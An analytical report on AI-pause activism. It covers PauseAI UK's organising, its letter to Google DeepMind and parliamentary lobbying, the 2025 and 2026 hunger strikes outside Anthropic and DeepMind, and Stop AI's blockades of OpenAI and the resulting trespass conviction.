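Recruitment often starts with a conference or a talk. Miller (2026) writes in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that people sign up for a speaker event much more readily than for a protest, so the chapter schedules the two close together and encourages everyone who registers for the event to register for the protest too. It did this in June 2025, when PauseAI volunteers met in London for training and protested outside Google DeepMind. By one commenter's count, more than 100 people signed up for the protest and about 75 came. Around 60 volunteers from various countries attended the training, so visitors may have made up much of the crowd.

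Those who want to do more can use Catalyse, an online platform that the chapter built. Volunteers look through projects, such as a local event or a visit to an MP, and claim a task that suits their skills, location and free time. They record what they have done so that someone else can take over. Miller told a supporter that people who only want news can join a WhatsApp community and receive occasional announcements.

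PauseAI UK starts a local group when a city has enough keen volunteers. The group gives a standard talk on the risks of AI, lobbies local politicians, advertises protests and helps people travel to them. Because the talk is already written, a new group doesn't need an expert, and the same volunteer can give it to many audiences. When members meet their MP, Miller wants as many of them as possible to attend, preferably in person.

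PauseAI Germany has a more detailed routine for starting groups. A full-time volunteer plans a city's first event with residents, travels there to help them hand out leaflets, and afterwards adds the new group to a monthly call with the others. The national chapter tries to keep the group going if its leader leaves. PauseAI wants every organiser to train others in this way, an approach it traces to Ella Baker, who helped build the American civil rights movement.

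When PauseAI advertised for a UK director, it told applicants it would judge them largely by the number of active members they recruited. By this standard the chapter was still small in June 2026. Miller told a commenter that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. The tens of thousands who signed up that September gave the chapter far more people to approach, although filling in a form takes much less effort than running a local group.

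### PauseCon

PauseAI held the first PauseCon, its training conference for volunteers, in London in June 2025. Speakers included Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The volunteers practised organising and public communication, then handed out leaflets and protested. Members of the German chapter later organised a statement that about 150 professors signed.

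About 80 people from 15 countries attended the second PauseCon, in Brussels in February 2026. After two days of workshops, they held a public conference in the European Parliament, which eight MEPs attended. Stuart Russell gave the main speech. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, argued that regulators could extend the code of practice under the Act to AI that companies use internally. Within weeks, people who had attended the workshops founded a Belgian chapter.

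New chapters are the best evidence that the training works. If none had formed, the conferences might only have brought existing enthusiasts together. Some founders would probably have started groups anyway, but the conferences introduced them to others who had already done it.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), 63 politicians accused the company of breaking voluntary promises it had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google and other developers had agreed there to test models before deploying them, with outside evaluators "as appropriate", and to tell the public about the testing and how governments were involved, if at all.

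Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A short one followed 22 days later, and on 28 April the company added 17 pages with the results of specific tests, according to TIME. A Google manager explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". But Google had already made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. The signatories argued that if anyone on the internet can use a model, the company has deployed it.

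They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for each model which governments and outside organisations had tested it and when. Their complaint about the delay was strong. Calling the April document "minimal" was less fair, and they did not mention the longer report that Google seems to have published in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). However, the April version did not name the outside testers, so their complaint about its contents was also partly justified.

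PauseAI volunteers collected signatures by emailing their own MPs. The 63 signatories came from more than ten parties, but only 14 were MPs, about 2% of the House of Commons. These included all eight MPs the Greens and Plaid Cymru then had, along with three Labour MPs, two Conservatives and one independent. The others were 20 peers, two bishops and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, gave the letter some authority on security. But only three Labour MPs had signed, so the government had little reason to fear a rebellion.

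Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. It also named three outside testers and revealed that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced systems, only after the public release. The company had not previously answered a journalist's question about government testing. The Seoul commitments did not clearly require it to give the institute early access, but it was supposed to disclose the institute's role. The letter and the TIME reporter's questions therefore seem to have produced one concrete result, the disclosure about the institute.

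Google released its next major model in November 2025. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in the announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that the UK institute had received early access. This time Google published safety results on the day of release, but a reviewer quoted on thezvi, an AI newsletter, was still disappointed by how little the company disclosed about outside testing.

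Miller points out that the early access came a couple of months after the letter, but the letter may not have caused it. Early access was not among the letter's three demands, and the company and the institute were already growing closer. In December Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it and the institute would extend their partnership from testing to joint research. It would help to know whether other companies had also started giving the institute early access. When asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done so, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

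Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had chosen Google because it was nearby, although other companies also seemed to have broken their promises. The choice was practical for a group with few volunteers, most of them in London.

### The Westminster Hall debate

On the afternoon of 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, where debates do not end in a vote on the topic. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had signed the August letter, opened the debate. He thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help and urged MPs to read the group's briefing (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025).

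Mohamed quoted scientists' warnings about extinction and asked for an AI bill and a dedicated select committee. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru came closest to PauseAI's demand. He wanted a global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Most other speakers concentrated on existing problems, including chatbots that give dangerous advice, sexual deepfakes, scams and the unpaid use of novelists' work.

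Shockat Adam, the Leicester South independent whom Assemble had supported in 2024, was one of three MPs who Miller believes used PauseAI's notes. He called for stronger oversight of AI but did not accept PauseAI's main demand, saying that "the question is not whether to halt its progression".

Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, made the most direct objection to a treaty. He thought it naive at best to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI, and wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly. PauseAI replies that governments could enforce a pause because only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The small number of suppliers would make cheating harder, but the countries that control the chips would still have to agree.

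Narayan, replying for the government, said that regulators should mostly deal with AI where people use it. He would not say whether or when ministers would introduce an AI bill. PauseAI UK was unlikely to change this position with one debate. People from ControlAI were also watching from the public gallery, so PauseAI UK was not the only campaign trying to influence MPs on AI.

After Miller said the debate had put the chapter in "a strong position" with MPs, a commenter asked how he knew, how many MPs had used the notes and how many strong relationships the debate had produced. Miller named Mohamed, Lake and Adam. Mohamed had since proposed one of PauseAI UK's amendments to a cyber security bill and had asked the group for advice on questions to ministers. Lake did not propose the amendment but kept in touch. PauseAI UK had gained one active ally and at least one friendly contact, which is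 a respectable result for such a small group. Only two of the letter's signatories, Mohamed and Lake, spoke in the debate, although Miller had written that several did.

The same commenter asked about a film screening in October 2025. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* says only that volunteers and MPs attended. Miller said the audience from Parliament was two MPs, one peer and four or five staff, and readily agreed that this was small.

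### Two routes to a pause

Miller describes two ways PauseAI UK could help bring about a pause. In one, it becomes a powerful interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Twenty of them in each constituency email their MP, ask for a meeting and all turn up. (Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 people.) The group also sends MPs a briefing whenever they deal with AI.

PauseAI UK's model is the US sugar lobby. Miller quotes a politician who had opposed it: "My phone did not stop ringing for the next five weeks." Some callers made pumps or boxes for sugar producers and feared for their jobs, while mayors called about local employers.

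The comparison has a weakness. Sugar producers lobby hard because each has a lot of money at stake, while the cost to everyone else is spread so thinly that few people complain. AI companies have the same concentrated financial interest, while the benefits of a pause would be spread across the whole population. PauseAI has to persuade people to work for a benefit they would share even if they did nothing. It can do this only if enough of them believe their own lives are in danger, or enjoy campaigning together.

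Miller estimated that, with its current staff and funding, the chapter had about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society. He thought having ten staff would raise the chance to around 50%. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at events, as dedicated. Even by that generous definition, the chapter would have to grow roughly a hundredfold to reach 10,000.

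The second route depends on an AI system causing a catastrophe that humanity survives. Until then, local groups keep giving talks and protests keep growing. When the catastrophe happens, millions of people suddenly feel threatened, which would be a moral shock on a national scale. PauseAI UK announces a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a treaty.

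The commenter tried to estimate how likely this was. He gave a 50% chance that protests would keep growing as they had, a 10% chance of a large enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government would then act because of a protest. Multiplied together, these come to 0.5%. Miller answered that a disaster would make the government much more likely to act, and he put the chance of one at about 30%. If the chance of continued growth stayed at 50% and the government then had an even chance of acting, the result would be 7.5%, or 15 times higher. These figures are guesses, but the estimate for the second route depends heavily on whether ministers would respond.

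In the most obvious precedent, around a million people marched through London in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the following month. A disaster could put ministers under more pressure than that march did, but they might respond by regulating only one company or one type of product. PauseAI UK's best argument for organising in advance is that somebody would need to have a proposal for a pause ready as an alternative.

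### Why it stays moderate

Many of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned before they joined. Miller considers this an advantage because he thinks newcomers make protests more interesting to journalists and the group more attractive to people who usually avoid politics. The group therefore uses a measured tone and hopeful images. It also avoids party politics, which allowed Siân Berry of the Greens and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne to sign the same letter.

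The group will talk about lost jobs or autonomous weapons, which Miller regards as important in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" to the argument about extinction. He sees the name PauseAI as a safeguard, because leaders who softened the demand would have to explain why the organisation kept the name.

PauseAI's refusal to associate with violent or illegal groups probably also helps it recruit, because people are more likely to bring a colleague or parent to a march if nobody expects to be arrested.

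PauseAI UK clearly shares one of the methods associated with Just Stop Oil, which is to campaign on a single demand. Its name describes that demand more accurately than Just Stop Oil's did. British ministers could stop licensing oil fields on their own, but a global pause needs other governments to agree. PauseAI UK has therefore added requests that Parliament could grant, such as a law making developers liable for harm their systems cause.

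Miller told Foot that a pause is easier to ask for than action on climate change because "we are not asking people to stop using energy". This is true of ordinary users, who could keep the AI they already have. But AI companies would have to give up the products they expect to earn the most from, so they would resist.

PauseAI UK does not block roads, seek arrests or throw soup at paintings. It has avoided the prison sentences that weakened Just Stop Oil, and teachers or civil servants can march without risking their careers. But it also gets less publicity. Just Stop Oil's small protests drew more newspaper coverage than Extinction Rebellion's far larger march. To get coverage, a lawful group needs either very large crowds or a cause that is already in the news, and until September 2026 PauseAI UK had neither for long.

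Both groups train recruits, but Just Stop Oil prepared people for confrontation and possible arrest, while PauseCon teaches them to organise and to speak to politicians. There is little sign that PauseAI UK learned this from Just Stop Oil. But PauseAI was willing to learn from other movements, as it planned to form alliances with climate activists and trade unions and to pay experts in organising and protest for advice. Unlike later groups in the Just Stop Oil network, it has not made a citizens' assembly its central demand, because it already knows what it wants governments to decide.

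### Money

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, including staff. PauseAI Global used to pay for everything, but under the federation each chapter has to raise its own money. When Miller published his review on 5 June 2026, the chapter had no funding beyond the end of that month. Six days later it had raised about £5,000. In a later appeal, PauseAI UK reported around £13,000 in donations over two months and enough money for about three more months of minimal spending. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, but donations usually slow after an emergency appeal. PauseAI Global could not easily have rescued it. The global organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out of money in October.

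The chapter was still protesting in mid-September, at the gates of Downing Street. It has decided to accept money from donors it won't name publicly, because much of the funding on offer comes with that condition. Donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as working for an AI company that might retaliate. But Miller acknowledges that a company or an investor could also use a protest group to damage a competitor.

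The chapter asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money comes from, whether they are acting for somebody else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the donation. Miller sits on the board with Meindertsma, Bostock and the writer David Wood. All four are long-standing PauseAI members, and Miller is the only one the group has ever paid. These checks are sensible, but outsiders have to trust the board to apply them, which is awkward for a group that criticised Google for not naming its outside testers. Just Stop Oil's critics, by contrast, could find out that Aileen Getty had helped to fund it.

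PauseAI France instead relies partly on its members, more than a hundred of whom pay a subscription. It employs its own staff and was the first chapter to support itself.

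## The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The London strike never involved more than two people, far fewer than PauseAI UK's protest at the same office in June, but the national press covered it and later marches took up a demand that came out of it.

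### Three fasts

On 1 September, Reichstadter, who was 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's building, where he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had helped found Stop AI but had left it in August, so he was acting alone.

Reichstadter had three demands, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day Reichstadter handed a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would fast until he got one.

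Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days, and neither company had responded to the protests, according to Morgan (2026). In the closing words that Morgan quotes, he accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting the companies and didn't mention his health.

Trazzi, a 29-year-old filmmaker who had worked in AI safety research, began his fast on 5 September in support of Reichstadter. Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI after deciding that the main problem was the race between companies rather than a technical one, travelled from Amsterdam and joined on the third day. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) describes them the next day sitting in camping chairs facing DeepMind's lobby, with Trazzi already getting tired on the stairs.

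On 11 September, his seventh day, Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet, who had said he would fast for one to three weeks, carried on. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that the London strike ended before Reichstadter's. DeepMind gave no direct answer, but Trazzi wrote on X that a close colleague of Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, had passed on his letter, so he assumed that Hassabis had read it.

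### How a hunger strike works

Unlike protesters who block a road and disrupt drivers, hunger strikers take the harm on themselves and try to make their target responsible for it. Onlookers may blame the target for refusing a demand when granting it would end the suffering. This works only if the target is able to grant the demand and enough people are watching for their blame to matter.

Sheremet argued that Hassabis should act on a statement he had signed in 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is a better argument than the fast itself, which shows only that the person fasting is sincere.

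Fasting also attracts attention that would normally require a crowd, partly because it shows commitment. It lasts for weeks, and the count of days gives reporters a reason to come back. In *Defiance AI-o*, Wilkins interviewed Reichstadter on day nine.

The suffragettes are the best-known British precedent. Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in Holloway prison in July 1909 to demand the status of a political prisoner, and the authorities released her after 91 hours. Other suffragettes copied her, and prisons soon began force-feeding them. In 1913 Parliament passed the law known as the Cat and Mouse Act, under which prisons released weakened hunger strikers and took them back once they had recovered. The government was responsible for these women because it had imprisoned them, so it had to feed them, free them or let them die. Anthropic and Google had no such responsibility for the three men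 outside their offices and could wait.

Climate activists had fasted in circumstances more like those of the 2025 strikes. A group of young people went on hunger strike in Berlin before the 2021 federal election and asked the leading candidates for a public conversation. The last two stopped after nearly four weeks, when Olaf Scholz, who later became chancellor, agreed to talk to them. The request was small, and Scholz was seeking votes that weekend. Reichstadter's request for a meeting with Amodei was no larger, but Amodei wasn't running for office.

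Reichstadter had already used the tactic in April 2022, when he fasted for 14 days to demand that the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. The method clearly spread from one cause to the other through him. The strikers did not invoke the suffragettes or the Berlin group in their interviews with The SF Standard and Waite. Reichstadter instead cited the biblical story of Abraham, who bargained with God to spare Sodom if it contained ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he told Sheremet on a video call.

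### The promise to pause if everyone does

Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. In an open letter, he asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models "if all the other major AI companies in the West and China" did the same. He complained to Waite that many people took this as a call to stop immediately. He had looked for a request that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

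If DeepMind stopped alone, it would fall behind, and its rivals would keep building the systems that Trazzi fears. A promise to stop if its rivals also stop would require nothing of DeepMind until they did, and by then none of them could take advantage. Executives often give the excuse that they would slow down if their competitors did. Asking for the promise tests whether they mean it, since anyone who does should be willing to make it.

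The promise also achieves less. Suppose five companies each promise to stop training if the other four do. All five can keep their word and carry on, because none has seen the others stop. Somebody still has to set a date, decide which models count and check that nobody is cheating. Trazzi regards the promises as a first step. In March 2026 he said a pause would be enforceable once everyone had agreed to the condition (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

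Whether he is right depends on what the companies want. If each would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, and fears only stopping alone, public promises are useful because they show each company that the others feel the same. But a company might most like to keep going while its rivals stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in it a promise achieves little without inspections and penalties.

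Mikhail Samin, who argued with Trazzi online during the strike, thought it extremely unlikely that all the companies would stop unless the American government made them. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on the government to do so. Others replied that Trazzi's demand was clever because DeepMind could grant it so easily, which would give campaigners for a pause something to show the public. Samin was probably right about how a pause would happen, but his alternative would require much more of a company, which would have to lobby against its own business.

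The demand has since helped with recruitment. Its precise, conditional wording persuaded the novelist Robin Sloan to join a San Francisco march in July 2026. He wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have come to a protest about "AI BAD".

### What Hassabis conceded

Hassabis had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter. He objected that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world, including China, needed to, and he asked who would have monitored the pause. He also thought a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and far more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems when it ended. Trazzi's condition meets the first objection but not the one about chips, unless the pause covers them too.

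At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, and described his old hope that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause would take international collaboration. Amodei also said that week that a slower pace would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

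Stop The AI Race (2026), the group behind the marches that Trazzi now helps to organise, told supporters that this answer showed Hassabis was open to a conditional pause, and that this had been the London protest's main request. PauseAI called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to take the same position.

Hassabis came close to meeting the demand, but he said only what he would probably advocate, when Trazzi had asked what DeepMind would do. He was also answering a journalist four months after the strike, with no mention of the strikers, so there is little reason to credit them with the change. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi draws much the same distinction when he complains that chief executives describe what they expect without committing to anything.

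In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, according to Stop The AI Race. On 21 March the group marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives for the conditional promise, and in July Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at another march with the same demand. Later in the year, several company leaders called for slower development. Hassabis proposed that companies show new models to an American standards body 30 days before launch and coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, Semafor reported. That would let companies keep racing until a test found major risks, whereas Trazzi wants them to agree to stop beforehand.

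### Reporters, passers-by and staff

Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, and Trazzi (2026), in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, also mentions coverage by The Telegraph and Sky News. That is a lot of press for three people, but nobody seems to have tested what readers understood from it. Trazzi complains about being misunderstood, which recalls the confusion over Just Stop Oil's demand.

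The strikers also reached AI researchers directly, without relying on reporters. Waite found that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, though many more walked past looking at the floor. One part-time researcher came out during the interview to ask what the protest was about. Trazzi says that DeepMind employees supported him internally. A few plausibly did, since many people at these companies worry about the same risks, but he has not shown that any of them pressed Hassabis to answer.

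Adil, a 28-year-old student, told Waite that he passed Google every day and had never seen anyone protest there, although PauseAI's supporters had protested outside DeepMind less than three months earlier. Passers-by are more likely to miss a crowd that leaves after an afternoon than a man who is still in his camping chair the next morning.

### The case against fasting

The harshest critics shared the strikers' fears. Some argued that DeepMind could safely ignore Trazzi if he was not willing to die, and that if he was, his death would deprive the cause of a capable campaigner and DeepMind could still ignore him. One commenter thought the San Francisco strike was closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate protest.

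Trazzi answered that he was watching his health, that medics nearby were ready to help and that a short fast was relatively safe. He fainted within days, so he had underestimated the danger, but he then stopped. Sheremet's fast of one to three weeks was not a threat to starve to death either. The dilemma is a good objection to a fast that relies on fear of a death, but a much weaker one to a fast meant to start conversations, and the London strike did start some. Reichstadter's fast is harder to defend on these grounds because he had announced that he would continue indefinitely.

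Samin argued instead that a hunger strike makes the target look like a villain for refusing, so it suits a just demand that the target might grant, backed by a strategy and a group of supporters. He thought the companies would never give in to a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter, that his own demand was reasonable and that he had not called Hassabis a villain. Samin answered that a protester who doesn't want to make the target look like a villain has chosen the wrong method. He had a point, because Trazzi was appealing to Hassabis as someone who might agree with him, but using a method that works mainly through blame.

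Trazzi hoped that others would follow his example, and when Waite asked whether more people might risk their bodies or freedom, he said, "That's the goal." Critics worried that he would draw people into greater risks than he was taking himself. Trazzi pointed out that he had only come to DeepMind because of Reichstadter, and he thought the London strike was doing good. This doesn't really answer the worry, because an organiser cannot choose who copies him or how far they go.

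### A second strike at Anthropic

A later hunger striker, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began his protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 23 November 2026. He was protesting against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him at a table laid with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

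Callender listed eight conditions and said that any one of them would end his fast, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Two are up to Anthropic:

- It could put a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
- It could halt all its AI work and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

Two more depend on governments, which could ratify a treaty or use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement within the United States. The other four, which include a decline in his health past limits he has set and finding a better use for his time, are not demands on anyone.

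These limits partly answer the critics who had asked in 2025 what would make the strikers stop. They also show Anthropic that it can wait. Callender hopes that waiting will embarrass the company. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days. The warning label is his most realistic demand, since Anthropic had already told investors about the risk in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. Few customers read that document, however, and Anthropic would still have to print the warning on its products. If it agreed, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

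## Stop AI: blockades, a trial and the split over non-violence

Stop AI is a small American group whose members break the law to campaign for a permanent government ban on smarter-than-human AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. Since then, the group has blocked OpenAI's doors, a member has gone to jail, and the group has accused one of its founders of renouncing non-violence. No other group has tried civil disobedience against AI companies for as long.

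### The break with PauseAI

Both founders had been involved in PauseAI, and Kirchner helped to organise one of its protests in 2024. By PauseAI's account, reported by Transformer, they started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says "I kicked them out" in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), in Fortune. Both accounts come from PauseAI's side, but they agree that the dispute was about breaking the law. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI began.

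Reichstadter had practised civil disobedience for other causes. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

Stop AI has also quarrelled with people who share its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety research, and called the chair of the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic a "fucking murderer". Two months later somebody started shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about extinction from AI.

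### A ban instead of a pause

In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to destroy every AI model at least as capable as GPT-4 and to disband any company that exists only to build such models. The proposal would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. It would create a federal agency to protect Americans from AI, staffed only by people who believe that controlling a superintelligent system is impossible.

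PauseAI would end its halt once developers could prove their systems safe and the public had democratic control. Stop AI thinks such proof is impossible, because no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe for ever. If so, PauseAI's conditions would amount to a permanent ban. Regulators approve medicines, however, even though no experiment can show that they will stay safe for ever. Stop AI's case for a stricter standard depends on the scale of the disaster it fears, which, unlike a bad medicine, would kill everyone.

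The proposal's limits on computing power would restrict much more than its headline demand would. Stop AI would begin by banning any neural network trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the number it says GPT-4 needed. It then recommends lowering the limit to 10^12, ten trillion times less, and compares this with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The comparison confuses the total number of operations used in training with the number a computer can do each second. Watson could do 80 trillion operations per second, so it would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second, and an ordinary laptop would reach it in a few seconds.

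Nearly every neural network in use, including those that filter spam or read medical scans, took far more computation than that to train. Stop AI would phase such systems out slowly so that infrastructure doesn't collapse, though it considers collapse better than extinction. The group answers "Not necessarily" when asked whether it wants to ban all AI, but the number as written, which is probably a mistake, would leave very little AI legal.

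### Why Stop AI expects blockades to work

Stop AI plans to bring 3.5% of the American population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. The figure comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupying powers. Hardly any of these campaigns failed once that share of the population took part. Stop AI applies the figure to its own campaign by calling the American government tyrannical for not protecting people from AI, and then adds that the figure is only meant to show the power of peaceful protest. The research is of little use for estimating how many protesters a ban on AI would need, because dictators fall when their soldiers and officials stop obeying them, and an elected government doesn't face that danger when it rejects a policy.

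The other model is Just Stop Oil. In its proposal, Stop AI credits the British group with having "successfully pressured the UK parliament" into stopping new oil and gas licences, with far less than 1% of the population. Stop AI concludes that roadblocks and barricades at company entrances work. It is openly imitating Just Stop Oil, and the spread of tactics between movements is rarely so easy to document.

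Stop AI drew a doubtful lesson, however. The government denied that the protests had influenced it, and Just Stop Oil's members thought the part of the campaign that had gone unnoticed was the blockades of oil terminals, which most resemble a barricade at an office.

### Blocking OpenAI's doors

The blockades began in September 2024. Stop AI's event page inviting supporters to a trial lists a road blockade outside one OpenAI office on 12 September, and blockades of the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October.

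An organiser set out the plan for the October protest in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Kirchner and Reichstadter would block the gate, get arrested and return each time the police released them, until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would argue necessity, meaning that they had broken the law to prevent something worse. If they won, the organiser thought, Stop AI might be free to block AI companies "to our heart's content".

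That was far too optimistic. One jury's acquittal does not bind the next, and it wouldn't stop the police from clearing a doorway or a company from suing the people blocking it.

In its press release for the October protest, the group put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction at more than 99%. A commenter on the forum warned that only a fringe minority believed this, even among people worried about AI, and that the claim made Stop AI look like "an easily dismissible crank". The organiser agreed with much of the criticism of the press release and also thought it made no sense to suggest that AGI might be a year away, but defended the 99% as a long-run figure. The estimates that PauseAI has collected support the commenter, since even safety researchers give a far lower figure on average.

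The blockade that led to a jury trial took place on 22 February 2025, a Saturday, so it probably kept few people from their work. Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of an OpenAI office and sat down in front of it. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley who had been a union organiser at a San Francisco college.

OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and police arrested three people. They could have demonstrated almost as well from the pavement, but moving would have ended the blockade and any chance of a trial.

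### What a necessity defence must show

The standard example of necessity is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, defendants have to persuade the jury that all of the following are more likely than not:

- They acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm to themselves or somebody else.
- They had no adequate legal alternative.
- Their act did not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent.
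- They believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person in their position would have believed it too.
- They had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could easily show that she was sincere and hadn't caused the danger. The emergency was harder to show, because nobody could say the harm was about to happen that Saturday. The police had also just offered her a legal alternative. Even a juror who accepted that AI might kill everyone could doubt that a chain on one door would prevent it.

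Climate activists have met the same difficulties, with mixed results. In 2019 an appeal court in Washington state ruled that a trial judge should have let Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, argue the necessity defence to a jury. The court did not decide whether his action was justified.

### The subpoena and the trial

Preparing the defence gave Stop AI its most successful publicity. In November 2025 Sam Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Someone from the city's public defender's office jumped up and served Altman with a subpoena, an order to give evidence. Kaufmyn said her lawyer wanted his evidence to support the necessity defence, presumably by showing the danger of AI. She had joined the blockade partly because of his remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". The subpoena made national news. The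 court quashed it in December, and Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to issue it again.

Kirchner and Reichstadter had expected to go on trial in January 2025, but Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to do so in San Francisco. On the day she was due in court in 2026, Stop AI held a press conference outside City Hall, where about 20 of its members turned up, mostly wearing red. Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, was the only news outlet that came in response to their press release. Kaufmyn guessed she would get about 30 days in jail if she lost, and said she was willing to accept it.

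The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave expert evidence. The jurors did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). It is less clear whether the judge formally told them to consider the necessity defence.

In June the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jurors had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for their cause. Her press release describes a blocked door and a refusal to move, but no injuries.

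Kaufmyn's lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

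Kaufmyn, then 69, entered jail on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been in the county jail the previous December, accused of ignoring a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI, but Kaufmyn seems to be the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

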